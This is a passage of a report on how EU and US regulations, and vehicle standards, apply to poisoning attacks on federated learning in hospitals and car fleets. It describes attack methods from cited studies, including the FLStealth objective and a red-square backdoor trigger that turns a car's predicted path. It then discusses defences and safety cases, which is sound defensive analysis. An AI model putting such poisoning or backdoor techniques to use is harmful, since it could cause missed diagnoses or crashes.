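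The same sentence of Article 15 lists confidentiality attacks, without ranking them against poisoning. A maker who hides the hospitals' updates with secure aggregation can make a good case on confidentiality, but can no longer run most robust aggregation rules without resource-intensive protocols that compute on hidden updates. The maker has to justify this decision, and a notified body could reasonably question either choice.

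The amendment treats a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Makers of medical devices cannot use this provision because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

### Training data the maker cannot see

The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the requirements for training, validation and test data. The data must suit the system's purpose and represent its future patients well enough, with as few errors and gaps as possible. The maker's procedures must cover the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps. The maker must also look for biases that could affect people's health.

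A company that trains a model in a federation cannot open the scans and check them, as it could if it held the files, but it must still meet the requirements on data governance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 69*, developers may protect privacy by bringing the algorithm to the data, but this is "without prejudice" to those requirements.

The evidence therefore has to come from the hospitals. Each could run the same checking program and report how many cases it has by diagnosis, age group and scanner. A second radiologist could check a random sample of the labels. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the hospital's error rate is probably below 1.5%. At a site as small as Site 48 in the FeTS federation, which had 46 cases, the radiologist could check every label before training starts.

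The European Union also revised the rule on suppliers in 2026. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component or process for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Hospitals that supply updates probably count as third parties, although the text does not mention them. Even if they don't, a contract is the obvious way to secure label checks and access to fault records.

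Article 10 allows data to have the required characteristics either "at the level of individual data sets" or in combination. This suits federations well because no hospital has to be representative by itself. For example, a children's hospital can fill a gap that five general hospitals leave.

The aggregation rule can reopen that gap. In Malkani's tests on heart-disease data, the weighted median gave one honest hospital no influence on the model. The training data would still have formally included that hospital's patients. Article 10 regulates the data, not how much the model learns from each part of it, so a maker could comply with the article's wording and still sell a model that had learned nothing from the children's hospital. The word "aggregation" appears in the article only in a list of ways to prepare data, next to labelling and cleaning.

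Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets makers use such data for bias checks only if other data would not be enough, and other parties must not receive or access it. A federation can run these checks inside each hospital and send out only the scores.

### What the technical standards contain

The AI Act leaves technical detail to European standards. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the planned cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, at the Commission's request. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from May 2026. In Germany, public comment ran from 15 May to 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*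 (2026).

The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided according to the five verbs in Article 15. Under model poisoning, the heading for "control" is "Impact limitation", which fairly describes what robust aggregation does. Further clauses cover poisoning tests and acceptance criteria. None of the headings mentions federated learning or an aggregation rule, and the scope and published definitions contain no threshold for either.

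The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests that the choice will stay with the provider. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider could use another and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A standard built this way is unlikely to fix one value of f for every federation.

Another standard, EN 18286, is less specific to poisoning. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, and its draft went out for public comment in October 2025. Such a system sets out who approves changes and who keeps the records, so the standard is unlikely to include an aggregation rule.

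ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as a baseline for AI systems in real use and lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. The standard has 13 principles across five stages of a system's life, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. None of them prescribes an aggregation rule or a tolerable share of bad participants. According to the summary in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the standard excludes academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them, a description that fits many hospital federations. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act standards, so following EN 304 223 does not create a presumption that a device meets the Act.

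### What the FDA has made final

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI mainly through guidance, which describes what the agency would like to see in an application. Three documents matter most here.

| Guidance | State | Use for a federation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | Draft, January 2025 | Data, test results by site, poisoning |
| Planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 | Releasing retrained models |
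| Device cybersecurity | Final since 2023 | Secure connections and updates |

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising the first document was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Even final guidance is rarely binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the word "should" for what the agency recommends but does not require.

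The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance lists data poisoning as a threat and warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training, but it does not list forged updates. The agency recommends, at a minimum, feeding the software malformed inputs and hiring testers to try to break in. A backdoored model could pass both tests, because the scans that trigger the backdoor may be well formed and an attacker can use them without breaking in. A maker who relies on a robust aggregation rule would have to add tests in which some hospitals send bad updates during training.

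The advice on clinical testing is more useful for federations. The agency suggests reporting results separately by clinical site and by equipment, such as the brand of camera. This would reveal a model that does well on average but badly at one hospital. The agency also asks whether the test data is independent of the training data, for example because it comes from entirely different sites. Models can learn features specific to one scanner or hospital, and a test at the same hospital would not expose this.

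Small federations will find it hard to keep test data independent of training data. If all six hospitals train the model, the maker needs a seventh to test it. If the maker holds back one of the six for testing, that hospital's patients contribute nothing to training, and the smallest possible robustness coefficient for f = 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

Results for a single hospital may also rest on very few cases. If a model misses none of k cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/k, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 30 cases that limit is 10%, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 cases. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, collecting 300 cases takes about three million scans. The FDA asks for enough patients to make subgroup figures meaningful, but it expects statistically conclusive results for a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim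 about it.

The cybersecurity guidance sets general aims for devices, including authenticity, confidentiality and timely security updates. For a federation, authenticity would mean that the server can check that a model update came from the right hospital and was not changed in transit. This check would stop outsiders from impersonating a hospital, but it would not catch a genuine hospital with swapped labels, because that hospital's updates would be correctly signed. Beyond the guidance, section 524B of the US device statute imposes legally binding cybersecurity duties on makers of devices that can connect to the internet.

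### Approving a model that keeps changing

Test results describe one version of a model. A federation that retrains every month produces a new version every month, and each may contain a new error. Its membership can also change, and the original evidence for the aggregation rule may then no longer apply. If two of six hospitals leave, for example, the smallest possible robustness coefficient for f = 1 doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and Krum is no longer valid.

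The FDA allows for planned changes to medical AI through a predetermined change control plan. In the original application, the maker describes each future change, how it will develop and test the change, and what risks the change brings. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application for each. The FDA's final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

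A plan for a federation might cover retraining by the same six hospitals with the same rule and f, provided the new version does at least as well at every hospital. It could also cover what happens when a hospital joins or leaves. Using the model for a different disease would almost certainly require a new application. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

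In the EU, devices already on the market before 2 August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The EU did not say whether new weights alone count as a significant change, so a federation that sells a model in 2027 and keeps retraining it should probably assume that it will lose the exemption at some point. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

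Frequent releases also give an attacker more chances. Suppose the maker's tests miss a tampered model 5% of the time, independently for each release. If releases are monthly, an attacker who tries every time for two years has a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of getting at least one tampered model through. With a release every six months, the chance is 19%. The federation could therefore train continuously but release only a few fixed versions, each after full testing. The last rounds before a release need the closest monitoring, since backdoors planted near the end of training last longest.

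Article 15 also requires systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In a hospital, this could happen if the model marks a scan as clear, a busy radiologist agrees, and the scan returns as a training example with the wrong label. All six hospitals use the same model, so their training data would acquire similar errors, and a robust aggregation rule would not flag the resulting updates as unusual. Having radiologists label some scans without seeing the model's answer would help, because its mistakes could not influence those labels.

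### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The FDA recommends the version it recognises, together with AAMI CR34971, which applies the standard to machine learning. In the EU, manufacturers may include the AI Act's risk management in the process they already run under medical device law.

The maker identifies hazards, estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. The probability of harm depends on the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone, and robust aggregation is meant to reduce the first.

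Suppose each of six hospitals independently has a 5% chance of swapping its labels during a training run. The chance that at least one does is 26%, and a plain average has no guarantee against even one. A robust rule set to tolerate one faulty hospital (f = 1) loses its guarantee only if two or more are affected, and the chance of that is 3.3%. If tests before release catch nine bad models out of ten, the chance of releasing one is about 0.3%. These figures are invented, and they assume that damage within the guarantee is small enough to accept, which the maker would have to show. A fault in software that all six hospitals share would raise the 3.3%.

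Nobody can estimate the chance of a deliberate attack this way. In such cases, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use them to decide which protections the device needs.

The standard also requires makers to check whether a protective measure creates new risks. This may be the most important requirement for robust aggregation, which can discard updates from an honest hospital because its patients are unusual. A risk file that lists the trimmed mean as protection against swapped labels should also list missed diagnoses in children as a risk of using it.

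### An evidence list for six hospitals

Suppose five general hospitals and a children's hospital train a model that flags bleeding on head scans. The server gives all six equal weight and uses a trimmed mean with f = 1.

Raising f from 1 to 2 would reduce the probability of too many faulty hospitals from 3.3% to 0.2%. But it would also raise the smallest possible robustness coefficient from 0.25 to 1, and no rule could give a guarantee unless B², which measures how unequal the hospitals' gradients are, were below 1. With f = 1, B² only has to be below 4. With a children's hospital in the group, f = 1 is easier to defend.

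In the table, "demanded" means required by law. Requirements that come from the EU's AI Act apply from August 2028. FDA recommendations and everything in the last column are not legally required.

| Item | What the maker would show | What the rules contain | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Swapped labels, a planted backdoor, or a rule that ignores the children's hospital, each leading to missed bleeds | Risk management demanded in the EU and US | Listing the aggregation rule itself as a source of risk, which follows from ISO 14971 |
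| Assumed f | One hospital in six | Nothing | The number |
| Evidence for that f | Re-read labels, past export errors, access records, a list of software the hospitals share | EU: procedures for data origin, labelling and cleaning demanded | Using these records to estimate f |
| Stress tests | Training runs with each hospital faulty in turn, then each pair, for four faults: wrong labels, inverted scans, small shifts and a rare-case backdoor | EU: measures against poisoning demanded where appropriate. FDA draft: malformed-input and break-in tests recommended | These particular runs, 84 in all |
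| Per-hospital results | Missed bleeds, false alarms and number of cases at each hospital and at a seventh that did not train, plus each hospital's influence on the model | EU: declared accuracy demanded. FDA draft: results by site recommended | The measure of influence, and a minimum score for every hospital |
| Monitoring | Monthly miss rates by hospital, with a radiologist who reviews any drop | EU: monitoring after sale demanded. US: monitoring and reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions demanded | Separate alarms for each hospital |
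| Return to an earlier version | Every released version with its test results, and a rehearsed switch back | EU: backup plans named as an option. FDA draft: a plan for corrective action recommended | Keeping the training history, and a time limit for the switch |

The runs with two faulty hospitals exceed f by design. The aggregation rule may well fail in them, and the maker needs to know whether the tests before release would detect the failure.

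In the US, whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. The FDA generally does not require one for a device that resembles a product already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for the riskiest devices.

Switching back to the previous version may not be enough. If a hospital's labels became faulty in January and nobody noticed until June, every version released since January was trained on them. The maker has to go back to the last version from before January and retrain without that hospital's faulty data. That is possible only if the server kept the older weights and the hospital can tell when the fault began.

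## Road vehicles: experiments and rules to 2026

Car makers such as Toyota and Ford are exploring federated learning for detecting objects and predicting when a driver will use the turn signal, according to *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not show that any car on sale depends on a federated model, and it describes no production system comparable to Google's phone keyboard. Its experiment simulated 40 cars on a single graphics card.

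A fleet of cars shares features with both of the usual types of federation. It can have as many clients as a phone app, but the maker can give each car a cryptographic identity and recognise it in later rounds, as with a hospital. Owners and mechanics also have physical access to the cars for years.

### Predicting where the car should go

Garg and colleagues trained a network to predict a car's path from one camera image, as 17 points on the road ahead. They used the Zenseact Open Dataset, which contains traffic scenes from 14 European countries. The car's recorded position supplied the correct path, so nobody had to label the images by hand. There were 40 clients, four of them malicious. In each of the 30 training rounds, the server picked 10 clients at random, and each trained on 60 new images, because a car may have to delete old footage to make room.

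Their attack, FLStealth, is meant to do as much damage as possible while looking honest. A malicious client

1. trains an honest model on its data,
2. trains a second model that minimises D − c·L, where D is the mean squared difference between the two models' weights, L is the second model's prediction error and c is a small constant, and
3. sends the second model to the server.

The client therefore looks for a model that predicts very badly but has weights close to the honest ones. Garg and colleagues set c to one billionth because the differences between weights are tiny compared with the prediction errors.

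The table gives the error on test images, averaged over the last ten rounds and over ten runs. The last four defences use labelled images that the server holds.

| Defence | No attack | Wrong labels | Reversed training | Shuffled weights | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
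| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.26 million |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.19 billion |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The errors can be this large because the error of a predicted path has no upper limit, unlike a classifier's error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Once the path leaves the road, a larger error makes no practical difference, so a model with an error of 484 is as useless as one with an error of 342 billion. The averages don't show how many of the ten runs failed, because one disastrous run is enough to raise an average into the millions.

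Among the rules that only compare updates with one another, Krum and Multi-Krum performed best under attack, although Krum's proof did not apply. Garg and colleagues used ten clients in each round and set f, the number of malicious clients the rule should tolerate, to 4. The proof requires more than 2f + 2 clients, which here means at least eleven. Both rules also increased error when there was no attack, and Krum's error was 14% higher than the plain average's.

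Loss Defence tests each client's model on the server's images and drops the four worst. This works well against FLStealth, which is designed to produce a bad model, but fails against shuffled weights. A network with shuffled weights can still predict well on its own, but averaging it with the others gives a bad model, much as averaging two networks trained from different random starting points does.

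With LFR, the server instead leaves out one client at a time and tests how the average changes. This method has trouble with two attackers whose errors partly cancel, because removing either one makes the average worse. The server therefore keeps both and drops four other clients, which gives the attackers more weight. LossFusion runs LFR and Loss Defence separately and keeps whichever result does better on the server's images. It was the only defence in the table that kept the error near 3 under every attack.

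These results favour defences that use server data, because the server's images came from the same dataset as the clients'. Garg and colleagues also divided the images among the clients at random, which they say is unrealistic because consecutive images from one car share the same weather and surroundings. With a realistic split, honest clients' updates would differ more from one another, and all rules that compare updates would probably do worse.

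### How often sampling defeats the trimmed mean

The trimmed mean in this experiment removed two clients at each end. Four of 40 clients is only 10%, but the server picks ten at random and will sometimes pick more than two of the four. The chance of picking exactly k malicious clients is

C(4, k) · C(36, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

| Malicious clients picked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
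|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one round | 30.0% | 44.4% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Three or more appear in about 4.2% of rounds. Over 30 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0417)³⁰ ≈ 0.72

The trimmed mean therefore loses its guarantee at some point in about 72% of training runs. Over 110 rounds, a short run for a production system, the chance of this happening at least once is above 99%.

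The calculation assumes that the rule trims each weight separately, as Yin and colleagues proposed, but Garg and colleagues describe sorting the clients' updates by magnitude. If they sorted whole updates, the rule was weaker still, because even a single false update of ordinary magnitude would survive trimming. Sampling is therefore a likely cause of the trimmed mean's failure under FLStealth, but perhaps not the only one.

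Trimming more clients reduces the risk but raises the error that no aggregation rule can avoid. The last column gives the smallest possible robustness coefficient, f/(n − 2f).

| Clients per round | Trimmed at each end | Chance of too many attackers in 30 rounds | Smallest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | over 99.9% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2 | 72% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3 | 6.7% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |

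Sampling more cars is better. If the server samples 20 cars per round and trims four at each end, it trims the same share as before, but the four attackers can never exceed the limit. This doubles the communication.

In a very large fleet there is no such hard limit, but larger samples still help because the share of attackers varies less from round to round. If 10% of the fleet is malicious and the server picks ten cars per round and trims two at each end, the chance of picking more than two malicious cars in at least one of 30 rounds is 89%. If it picks 100 and trims 20 at each end, the chance of picking more than 20 is about 2.4%. The share of malicious cars matters even more. At the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones with poisoned data, picking ten cars per round would keep the risk to about 4 in a million.

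### A backdoor that turns the car

Garg and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the path predictor. Each malicious client added a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position in 30% of its images and bent the last five of the path's 17 points to the right. Altering a larger share of images made the client's model easy to identify as malicious, and with a much smaller share the model didn't learn the trigger.

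| Defence | Error on normal images | Error with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 |

The differences look small because the score averages over the whole path, and the attack changes only its end. If the 0.20 increase with LossFusion comes entirely from the last five points, the error at each of them rises by 0.68. Garg and colleagues looked at the predicted paths and found that the Multi-Krum model followed the trigger too, although Multi-Krum seems to do best on the score.

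They then photographed a road in Singapore with a person holding up the pattern on a laptop screen, and edited the person out of a second copy. The model trained with LossFusion predicted a reasonable path without the person, but with the pattern in view it predicted a right turn, the opposite of the intended direction. The test used two pictures rather than a moving car, but it shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset.

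LossFusion withstood every attack on overall accuracy in the first set of results, but it can miss backdoors because it evaluates models by their error on ordinary images, where a backdoored model does well. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Garg and colleagues observed that after a single successful round, every client starts from a model with the backdoor, which can make later false updates harder to detect.

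### Traffic lights and road surfaces

*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compares 14 aggregation rules on images of red, yellow and green traffic lights. The simulation ran for 200 rounds with 20 cars, five of them malicious, and the cars had different mixes of data. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the rules. Its last two columns cover seven attacks.

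| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.7 | 99.7 | 51.3 |
| Krum | 98.4 | 98.6 | 84.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| Median | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| FLTrust | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| DnC | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| FoolsGold | 51.2 | 51.2 | 45.9 |

Most of these attacks were too weak to reveal differences between the aggregation rules. The plain average lost less than two points under six of the seven attacks. It failed only when the attackers enlarged their updates, and norm clipping would have limited the size of those updates.

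The scores 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92% recur among the rules that broke down, and they add up to exactly 100%. Most likely, each of these models gave the same answer for every image, and the scores are the shares of the three colours in the test set. If so, the rarest colour, probably yellow, makes up 2.92% of the images, and a model that never recognised a yellow light could still score 97.1%. A difference of one or two points in overall accuracy could therefore be harmless or could mean that the model misses most yellow lights. The experiment needs a separate score for each colour to distinguish these cases.

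Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, measured this kind of targeted error directly. Their networks classify a road's friction, material or unevenness from camera images, so that a car can slow down before it reaches a bad stretch. Malicious cars relabel one class as another, for example "uneven" as "smooth". The reverse mistake would mostly slow traffic, but this one could cause a crash. The server in FedTrident

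1. examines the final layer of each car's model to find the two classes that an attacker seems to be confusing,
2. groups the cars by the weights connected to those two classes and leaves out the suspicious group,
3. lowers the rating of each suspicious car, raises the others' and excludes any car whose rating falls too low, and
4. removes an excluded car's earlier contributions from the shared model.

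The last step deals with false updates that have already been accepted, which most robust rules do not. Across six networks, FedTrident did about as well under attack as without one. It was compared with eight alternatives, including Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. It beat the best of them by an average of 9.49% on the share of dangerous roads that the model recognised and by 4.47% on the attack's success rate.

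FedTrident is designed for one kind of attack, in which the false labels all confuse the same two classes. Excluding a car because of its rating also has larger consequences than rejecting its update for a single round. If the server wrongly excludes the few cars that regularly drive on ice, it permanently loses their data and removes their past contributions to the model.

Some designs use federated learning to protect cars from cyberattacks rather than to drive them. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), cars jointly train a model that detects attacks, and a cloud server records where each update came from and leaves out those that deviate strongly from the majority. The stated remaining risk is an attacker who controls more of the fleet than this rule can tolerate, and the proposed response is to monitor detection accuracy across the fleet for changes. That could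 reveal a general decline, but an unused backdoor would not affect that accuracy.

### Standards for faults, weaknesses and AI

The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera cannot make out a pedestrian in fog.

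A model trained on false updates doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The car's computer runs the model correctly, so a missed pedestrian looks like the kind of weakness ISO 21448 covers. But the cause may be a software fault that swapped labels, or an attack, which is a cybersecurity matter. Three different teams at a car maker can therefore be responsible for the same bad weights.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It is a voluntary specification. According to its introduction, AI uses vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements. It concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the AI part of the vehicle is safe. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object detector.

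ISO/PAS 8800 has several clauses that matter for a federation, including those on analysing the safety of datasets, collecting data from cars in use, and retraining and re-approving a model. None of its clause headings mentions poisoning or federated learning. Another clause covers confidence in the software tools used to build a model, and a vehicle maker could reasonably treat the aggregation server as such a tool and test it accordingly. ISO limits the specification to AI elements inside the vehicle, such as the trained model, and leaves the development of outside elements to other guidance. The server is outside the vehicle, but it produces the weights that the vehicle runs, so it would be hard to argue for the model's safety without examining the server.

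ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. An engineer would therefore use ISO/TS 5083 for the safety argument about the car and ISO/PAS 8800 for the one about the model.

### UN regulations and their status

WP.29, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes vehicle regulations for use in many countries. Its Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires makers to run a cybersecurity management system that finds and reduces risks throughout a vehicle's life. A maker that trains on its fleet could list forged training updates and tampered recordings among those risks. Regulation 156, also in force since 2021, requires a similar system for software updates, which is how new model weights reach the car.

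On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. Neither text had direct legal force by early December 2026.

| Text | How it takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
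|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals | Draft until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Each country writes it into national law | Adopted, awaiting national rules |

Connected Automated Driving expected Regulation 185 to enter into force within about a month. However, in its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls the regulation a draft and gives the parties six months to object. It becomes binding at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles among the types the regulation covers. The other text, identified in Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as Global Technical Regulation 26, leaves more to each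 country. A country that decides it cannot adopt such a regulation only has to give its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Both texts require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must run a safety management system, submit a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report that accompanies UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation, since the guidance document recommends no single method and makers are expected to explain how they apply it.

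A maker that uses federated learning should therefore not expect the regulation to set a value of f or an approved aggregation rule. It would have to justify its choice of both in the safety case and persuade the authority that its reasons are sound. Authorities may find those reasons hard to judge. UNECE's *AI* proposed a working group on the subject partly because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI.

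That group's drafts contain the clearest mention of poisoned data in the UN's work on vehicles. An April 2026 catalogue of 23 risks, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes data poisoning and lists the standards that could help with each risk. A May draft places data poisoning under data management. The summaries do not mention federated training. In June, the group sent WP.29 a first version of its guidance, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulated Automotive Safety Systems*. WP.29 then extended the group's mandate by a year, and GlobalAutoRegs lists June 2027 as the target for a formal document.

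Earlier advice from the same forum affects how often a federation can release a model. In 2024, UNECE recommended that software updates from AI should not significantly change a certified function unless the maker resumes certification. A car can comply and still take part in training by training one copy of the model in the background while it drives with another. The maker then releases new weights only after testing them. Without this separation, a false update could affect thousands of moving cars one training round later.

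### Why the AI Act mostly does not apply directly

The EU treats vehicles differently from medical devices. Before a maker can sell a new type of car in the EU, an authority must approve it under vehicle law. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI safety components in such vehicles as high-risk but exempts them from nearly all the usual duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15's duty to guard against poisoning. Under Articles 107 and 109, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

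Those requirements can therefore apply to car makers only through later vehicle legislation. The European Union's existing rules for approving fully automated vehicles cover the maker's safety management system, the traffic scenarios it must consider, the assessment of test results from simulations and the data it must report from cars in use. Requirements on training data or false updates would fit most naturally in a future revision of these rules.

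In the meantime, a manufacturer could cite the poisoning clauses of CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard in a safety case as evidence of good practice, but following them would not create a legal presumption of conformity.

### A safety case from the car down to the aggregation rule

Suppose a carmaker trains a camera model to detect pedestrians. In each of 1,000 rounds, the server picks 100 cars from a large fleet and applies a trimmed mean with f = 10. A separate radar system can also trigger the brakes. The table starts with the claim that matters to the public and works down to the aggregation rule, with each claim depending on the ones below it.

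| Claim | Evidence the maker needs | What a convergence bound contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The car is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Scenario tests, road trials, monitoring after sale | Nothing |
| It brakes for pedestrians whom such a driver would avoid | Braking tests in many conditions | Nothing |
| Camera and radar together detect those pedestrians in time | Tests of each sensor alone and of both together | Nothing |
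| The released camera model misses very few pedestrians | Tests on new roads, by light, weather and region, and searches for backdoors | Very little |
| Training works despite up to ten false updates per round | Simulated faults and attacks | A limit on the gradient that remains, under assumptions about honest cars |
| Each combined update stays close to the honest mean | Proof for the rule, tests of the server's code | Nothing, but it relies on this claim |
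| At most ten of the 100 cars in a round send false updates | Car identities, access controls, fault records | Nothing, because it assumes this claim |

For 100 clients and f = 10, Allouah and colleagues' proof gives the trimmed mean a κ of at most 0.84. This means the squared distance between the trimmed mean and the mean of the honest updates is at most 0.84 times the variance of the honest updates. The bound holds for any false updates, including ones nobody has thought of, which testing could not establish. The maker still has to test the server's program, since the proof doesn't cover programming errors.

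The step from one round to a whole training run is weaker. The convergence bound allows a final gradient about 1.8 times as long as the typical difference between one car's gradient and the average. It also assumes that the same clients report in every round, whereas this server picks different cars each time. The maker would have to extend the proof to random sampling or rely on experiments.

If 1% of cars send false updates, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 rounds exceeds the limit of ten bad cars is about 6 in a million. But if a faulty software release corrupts the labels in 30% of the fleet, almost every round exceeds the limit. Releasing software in stages reduces this risk, provided the first cars to get it stay out of training until the maker has checked their labels.

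The bound on the gradient does not limit how many pedestrians the model misses, so the released model needs its own tests. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 separate encounters without a miss. A hundred frames of the same person are not 100 independent tests. Even a perfect result would cover only the conditions in the test. It would not reveal a backdoor like the one in Singapore unless somebody in the test happened to hold up the attacker's pattern.

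An independent backup sensor limits the harm from what the tests miss. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss about one in 100,000. When an attacker triggers a backdoor, the camera misses every time, so the combined miss rate rises a thousandfold to one in 100. The maker has to decide whether the radar alone is good enough in that case. The radar's software should also come from outside the camera's federation, or one bad release could affect both sensors.

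The car can also compare the two systems while it drives. If the radar detects an object in the lane and the camera reports a clear road, the car can slow down and record the disagreement. For a path predictor like the one Garg and colleagues attacked, a separate program could check each predicted path against a map and the detected road edges. This check would reject a sudden turn into a wall, but it might accept a wrong turn into a side street. If the recorded disagreements cluster on cars with one software version, or start with one release of the model, they also help engineers decide which training updates to examine first.
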